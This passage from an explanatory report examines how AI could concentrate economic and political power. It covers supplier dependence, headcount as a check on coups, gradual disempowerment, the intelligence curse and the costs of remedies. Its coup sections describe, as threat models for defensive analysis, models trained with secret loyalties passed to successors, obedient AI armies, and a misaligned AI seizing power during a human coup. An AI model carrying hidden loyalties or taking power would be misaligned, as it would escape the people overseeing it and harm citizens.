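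Being small and independent did not protect Anthropic's customers. If 1,000 studios had built their work around Fable 5, all of them would have lost it on the same day, including American studios with only American staff. They could have switched to another developer's model, which is why easy switching matters even when prices are low. But other American developers are subject to the same government, so accounts with two of them protect a studio better against one company's decisions than against the US government's. An open-weight model on the studio's own computers would have kept running, though its output would have been somewhat worse.

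The episode shows that a developer doesn't fully control its own models, and that a government can affect thousands of firms through a single supplier. It is weak evidence about whether developers exploit their customers, since Anthropic lost sales too.

### Who keeps the gains?

Profit margins suggest that chip suppliers are keeping a large part of the gains for now. Nvidia's 75 percent margin is about 20 points above its closest competitor's. In 2024, model developers barely covered their running costs, and fast-growing AI application companies keep only about a quarter of their revenue after direct costs, far less than ordinary software companies. A chip shortage could give chip suppliers the same margins without lasting market power, so the test is whether those margins survive once cloud companies have enough chips of their own.

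Margins at small producers are harder to interpret, because competition can force producers to pass their savings on to customers. Before the tool existed, an animated film sold for €6 million. The table compares a cheap tool with an expensive one, assuming that studios have a margin of €300,000 in either case.

| Fee for the tool | Wages | Left for the studio | Price of the film | Film buyer saves |
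|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.3m | €3m | €0.3m | €3.6m | €2.4m |
| €1.5m | €3m | €0.3m | €4.8m | €1.2m |

The studio makes the same profit in both rows, but in the second the supplier gets five times as much and the film buyer saves half as much. Evidence on who benefits must therefore include the final product's price as well as the supplier's fee.

The fee should also be measured per finished task, not by the advertised price per thousand words of output. If the price per word halves but a newer model writes three times as many words for the same task, the customer pays 50 percent more. A better result may justify the higher price, so a fair comparison holds quality constant.

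A developer's entry into its customers' markets is the hardest sign to interpret. If a developer launches a coding tool and independent companies lose customers, its tool may simply be better. It would be more worrying if the developer charged those companies so much for the model that its own tool would lose money at the same rate, or if it gave its own tool the newest model months earlier.

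## What would these changes in scale do to the distribution of power?

A developer can make money by overcharging its customers, but an organization can also have power over people who never bought anything from it. How it can use that power has depended partly on how many workers it needs. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run its business, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. The leaders of such undertakings need workers who find the work at least acceptable, because those who don't can refuse orders, leak plans, strike or leave.

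### Headcount as a check on power

Suppose an official needs help to rig an election, and each person asked has a 1 percent chance of refusing and telling a journalist. The table shows how the chance of keeping the plan secret depends on the number of people the official must ask.

| Helpers needed | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| 3 | 97% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

If AI reduces the number of helpers from 500 to three, a plan that was almost hopeless becomes almost safe. But the table assumes that people decide independently, while soldiers and officials usually watch what others do. A post on the forum LessWrong, also called *Extreme power concentration*, notes that researchers therefore model coups as coordination games, in which people join if they expect enough others to join, so thousands may go along with a coup they expect to succeed. Needing many people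 makes abuse harder but doesn't prevent it, since large organizations have also committed mass murder.

AI agents could refuse orders too, if developers train them to obey the law. But identical copies tend to make the same decision, so if one copy obeys an illegal order, the other 499 probably will too. Anyone who can retrain the model can also train it not to refuse.

Disobedience matters most when weapons are involved. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and raises the question of whether military AI could allow the same kind of disobedience.

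Smaller headcounts disperse power only if the number of independent organizations grows. Employees can check an organization's power from inside, as customers, rivals, courts and voters can from outside. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees verifies identity documents for half of a country's banks, and AI lets ten employees do the same work. People it wrongly rejects still can't open an account at those banks, but only ten employees are left who might notice and object. If 100 companies with ten employees each shared the work, a rejected customer could try a bank that uses a different company.

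### Could a small group seize a country?

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a small group take over a state. The argument has three premises: AI becomes better than people at the work a coup requires, a small group controls that AI, and the AI helps the group take power. Davidson compares this to the more familiar fear that a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers didn't intend, seizes power for itself. The main difference is whether the group or the AI ends up in charge.

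80,000 Hours describes several ways to get control of enough military AI. A government might build systems that obey the head of state instead of the law. A developer, or a few people inside it, might give models a secret loyalty that they pass on to later models. A group with much better hacking tools might take over other people's systems.

None of these ways of seizing power requires a giant firm. Secret loyalties are most dangerous when there are few AI suppliers, because one developer's models may then work in the army, the police and the ministries at once. A head of state who commands the army's AI could seize power even if ten competing companies supplied the obedient drones. But all of them require AI to replace soldiers and officials who could refuse orders.

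Competition among developers therefore protects against some coups but not others. It makes it harder for one developer to gain a large lead, and lets a government buy from several at once. Suppose each of four developers has a 2 percent chance of hiding a loyalty in its models. If the government buys everything from one, there is a 2 percent chance that all its systems are compromised. If it buys equally from all four, the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to about 8 percent, but a single disloyal developer controls only a quarter of the systems.

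History also gives some reason for optimism, because mature democracies almost never have coups. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* attributes this to their legitimacy, professional norms and the many officials who can block a decision. But all three work because anyone seizing power needs many people to cooperate, so the historical record is a weaker guide if AI can replace those people.

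A coup leader would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on the post by Davidson and colleagues argues that a human coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power, because the leader couldn't easily use people to control it. That risk may deter leaders who doubt their AI, but it makes a coup attempted anyway more dangerous for everyone else.

### Could people lose power without a coup?

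*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone planning it. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures broadly serve people because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and wages about 60 percent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even harmful ideologies have needed enough healthy followers to spread them.

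If AI takes over this work, the systems depend less on people. People also have less deliberate control over them, because without wages they have less to spend and can't strike. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, since companies and countries that insist on close human oversight may lose to those that don't.

The argument requires only that AI reduce the need for human labor, so it holds even without a giant firm or a small number of AI suppliers. Suppose 10,000 companies with 100 workers each replace 90 of their workers with AI, and no new jobs appear elsewhere. No company has gained an advantage over the others, but 900,000 people have lost the ability to strike, and the government has lost the tax on their wages. Breaking up the companies would not reverse either loss.

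The government could tax the companies' profits and pay the 900,000 people an income, but they would then depend on a government that no longer needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's economic security would rest on whether the government continues to represent them.

The argument may be wrong about timing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even when AI improves quickly, people and organizations change slowly, so AI will take decades to transform the economy and institutions will have time to adapt. Evidence from firms partly supports them. Most firms have reported no effect on employment so far, and human reviewers still limit how much software firms can finish. But this evidence covers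 only the early years and can't show how long change will stay slow.

Labor may also keep its value until automation is nearly complete, as in one of the growth models described earlier. But Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified scenario, based on other research, in which wages rise and then collapse before AI can do everything. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that people's position is secure.

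The step from economic to political irrelevance is the hardest to judge. Retired people do no paid work, yet democratic governments pay their pensions and compete for their votes. This counts against Kulveit and colleagues, because the right to vote can protect people whose labor nobody needs. But retired people live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and no democracy has yet had a majority of voters whose labor its economy didn't need.

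### When a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) base a similar argument on the incentives of governments and companies. Governments build schools, roads and reliable courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and partly because unhappy citizens can vote them out or rebel. Companies pay well when they need scarce skills. If their revenue comes from AI rather than people's work, governments and companies lose much of their reason to invest in people.

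Drago and Laine base their model on countries that depend on oil or minerals, where rulers can often neglect the population and stay rich. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in power from the 1970s to the end of that period. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

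Drago and Laine cite research that attributes generous welfare in some oil-rich autocracies, including Oman, to credible threats of revolt. They fear that AI surveillance and armed drones would remove such threats. Norwegians did not have to rely on the threat of revolt because Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

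Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's, and mining provides about a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's. But most Congolese live in extreme poverty even though their government gets nearly the same share of its revenue from resources as Norway's does, so the share is a poor warning sign unless one also considers a country's institutions.

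The intelligence curse could arise even if thousands of firms earned the profits from AI, because a government that taxed them all would still have little financial reason to educate workers. Drago and Laine expect a few AI developers, chip companies and states to control the new source of income instead. That would make the problem worse, because a government would listen most to the few companies that fund it.

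The law gives governments power over these companies, at least for now. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models. The same month, the heads of several AI developers joined world leaders at the Group of Seven summit. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts, and 75 percent of respondents expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state. Almost 70 percent expected leading AI developers to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035. These are forecasts, and the June order shows that a government can still overrule a developer. But such an order protects citizens only if they can hold the government to account.

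### One country or company that outgrows the rest

Some later work depends much more on concentration. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, considers whether the country leading in AI could grow until its economy dwarfs all the others. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grows by 30 percent a year while everyone else grows by 3 percent. It has half of world output after about five years and 99 percent after about 25. At the same growth rates, a company that starts with 1 percent needs about 20 years to reach half.

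The company would have to stop rivals from copying its technology for all that time and stop its own government from intervening. Forethought considers a company less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still "strikingly plausible". A company could grow this way if it coordinated AI agents so well that it took over whole industries, though such a firm only breaks even in the giant-firm model described earlier. For countries, Forethought thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to outgrow authoritarian states by extending their limits on chip exports.

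A leader might also make a temporary advantage permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions filing patents on an enormous scale and influencing regulation while the lead lasts. Forethought discusses resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. It concludes that these resources could secure an existing lead, but would create one only if a modest lead on Earth let a country claim nearly all of them.

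### What if everyone has cheap AI?

Cheap AI can also help people who have little power now. Suppose a citizens' group suspects corruption in 5,000 pages of government contracts. Experts would charge €50,000 to read them, but an AI agent could do it for €50. The group can now afford to check the government's work, while the government gains little by having its own AI read the same pages.

In lobbying, each side gains from outspending the other, as rival film studios do with effects. If AI lets both a small group and a large company write to every member of parliament, the company can still pay for more letters, better arguments and follow-up calls. Cheap AI therefore helps the weaker side most with work that it only needs to do once and do well. A small state might use it to examine a trade agreement as thoroughly as a large state does, but still be unable to match the larger state's army.

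Terrorists and criminals are also limited by how many people they can recruit. Suppose a biological weapon used to require 20 specialists, any of whom might have backed out, and one person can now build it with AI. If one person in a million would try, the chance that at least one does is 0.01 percent when 100 people have access to the AI and 63 percent when a million do.

Giving a single organization control of AI would reduce this danger and could also end the race between developers, which tempts them to neglect safety. But Konwinski (2026) warns in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that centralizing could leave a handful of private companies deciding who may work on the most advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient through many layers of defense than restrict access to models. Drago and Laine also want stronger defenses, partly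 because fewer threats would weaken the case for central control.

Some threats are easier to defend against than others. A software company can send a security update to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. The case for restricting access is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for most software attacks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe.

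### Who could block whom?

Production and AI supply can each be concentrated or dispersed, which gives four combinations. The table compares them using this report's own inferences from the arguments above, not research findings. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* also uses a grid of four AI worlds, but it is about countries.

| Production | AI supply | Who could block whom |
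|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Large producers and suppliers can block each other by refusing to trade. If they merge or cooperate, only the government can stop them. |
| Concentrated | Dispersed | Large producers can replace any supplier and shut out small rivals. The government can control production through a few companies. |
| Dispersed | Concentrated | A supplier can cut off thousands of producers at once, and a government can do the same through the supplier. One producer can't hurt the supplier by leaving. |
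| Dispersed | Dispersed | No company can block many others. The government can punish individual users, but can't easily stop a dangerous use everywhere. |

Suppose a country has 1,000 news websites with three employees each, and all of them use one company's AI model to choose and write stories. The news looks diverse because each website has only a tiny share of readers. But if the company trains the model to play down stories that harm its business, most of the websites may ignore the same scandal. Their employees could notice the omission, though they may rely on the same model to follow the news.

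If the websites could choose among ten competing models, they would probably not all miss the same story. But if one large media company bought the websites, its owner could order all the journalists to ignore the scandal, whichever model they used. Having many suppliers therefore protects against interference by one supplier, but not by the company's owner.

When one company dominates the media and another dominates AI development, each may expose the other's scandals as long as their interests differ. This protection is fragile because two companies can reach an agreement far more easily than 1,000 can. A government can also pressure two companies more easily, which helps a good government enforce the law and a bad one control the news.

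When both are dispersed, people have the most alternatives, but it is also harder to stop someone who uses AI to plan an attack. Even then, a few chip makers and data center owners may have hidden control. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* notes that anyone who runs open-weight models on a large scale still depends on them.

Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* points out that the ability to block others is harmful only if someone uses it in a way that disempowers people. Still, none of the four combinations restores the power to strike. Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse could occur in any of them if AI takes over enough work. A coup by a head of state with an obedient AI army could also occur in any of them. Secret loyalties are a greater danger when supply is concentrated, and misuse by small groups is a greater danger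 when it is dispersed.

### What would the remedies cost?

Competition policy is most useful when a few suppliers dominate. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that the public can't hold the AI industry accountable without confronting the power of its largest firms. Authorities could block mergers between AI developers and chip makers, or stop developers from favoring their own products. But competition can duplicate spending. Five developers that each spend €1 billion to train similar models spend €4 billion more in total than one would. Competition could also make developers less careful about safety. Competition policy also wouldn't help the 900,000 workers who lost their jobs at companies that were never dominant.

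A law that guarantees access would require developers to sell their models to everyone on equal terms, including their competitors. The 1,000 news websites could then criticize their supplier without fear of losing its model. But a regulator would have to supervise prices, and if it set them too low, developers would invest less. The law would also need exceptions for dangerous customers, and whoever decided on them would gain considerable power.

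Konwinski proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with the leading companies, which would be expensive. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* puts US government spending on nondefense AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, and private AI investment at more than $109 billion in 2024. A commons funded at a tenth of the private total would cost about $11 billion a year, over three times what the government spends on nondefense AI research.

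Open weights are a firmer guarantee of access, because nobody can take away a downloaded model. But that also means nobody can recall a model that turns out to help people make weapons, and users can remove its safeguards. Free models also don't make everyone equally powerful, because a company with 100,000 chips can run a thousand times as many copies as one with 100.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) similarly objects that publishing data freely benefits those with the most computing power. It proposes that the people who produce information bargain over it together. This could give them a larger share of the gains, but higher prices for data would hurt small developers more than large ones.

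Transparency about how developers use AI internally would help most against secret coups. Rules could require developers to report which models they use internally, what those models do and who can give them orders, while independent auditors look for secret loyalties. Such rules become more important as headcount falls, because whistleblower protections do less in a company with ten employees than in one with 10,000. Reporting costs much less than a research commons, but it can reveal trade secrets and security weaknesses. 80,000 Hours also warns that more government oversight of AI companies could help officials seize power, so courts and parliaments should receive the information too.

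Under shared control, several independent people or institutions would have to approve the riskiest uses of the strongest systems. Suppose five people decide independently, and each approves 90 percent of legitimate requests and 10 percent of abusive ones.

| Rule | Legitimate requests approved | Abusive requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 90% | 10% |
| Three of five must agree | 99% | 0.9% |
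| All five must agree | 59% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of five votes improves on a single decision-maker in both respects, while requiring all five blocks many legitimate uses. Either rule slows decisions, which could be dangerous during an attack. Both rules also fail if one person appoints all five voters or the same biased AI advises them. In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, an AI company holds only three of nine seats on a national oversight council, but it also supplies the council's AI advisers and gradually gains control of its decisions.

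Emergency powers need limits as well. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes that emergency AI systems shut down automatically on a fixed date and that an independent board be able to revoke permission sooner. However, a useful system may expire in the middle of a crisis. Internationally, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each nation insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. This would slow everyone's weapons, and a country that secretly broke the agreement could gain an advantage.

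Most of these remedies do not address the declining need for human labor. Sharing the profits would help people who lose their wages. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026) reports that nearly seven in ten Americans would require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public fund. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, and investors might put less money into new companies. Whoever managed the fund would also gain influence over the industry, so people would again depend on their ability to control the government.

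A country could instead keep people in the institutions where refusal matters most, such as the army, the police and the courts. Suppose these institutions cost 4 percent of national income and AI could do the same work for half as much. Keeping the people would then cost an extra 2 percent of national income every year. That is a lot, but far less than banning automation throughout the economy would cost.

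The people would also need enough time and authority to refuse. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) lists overreliance on automation and gaps in oversight among the features that let AI systems support authoritarian practices, even in democracies and even when the AI isn't very advanced. Programmers who reviewed AI-written code approved more of it as they gained experience, and a police officer who approves hundreds of AI decisions a day may also come to approve more of them. An army could keep its headcount and still lose the check its people provide if officers start approving decisions without reviewing them.
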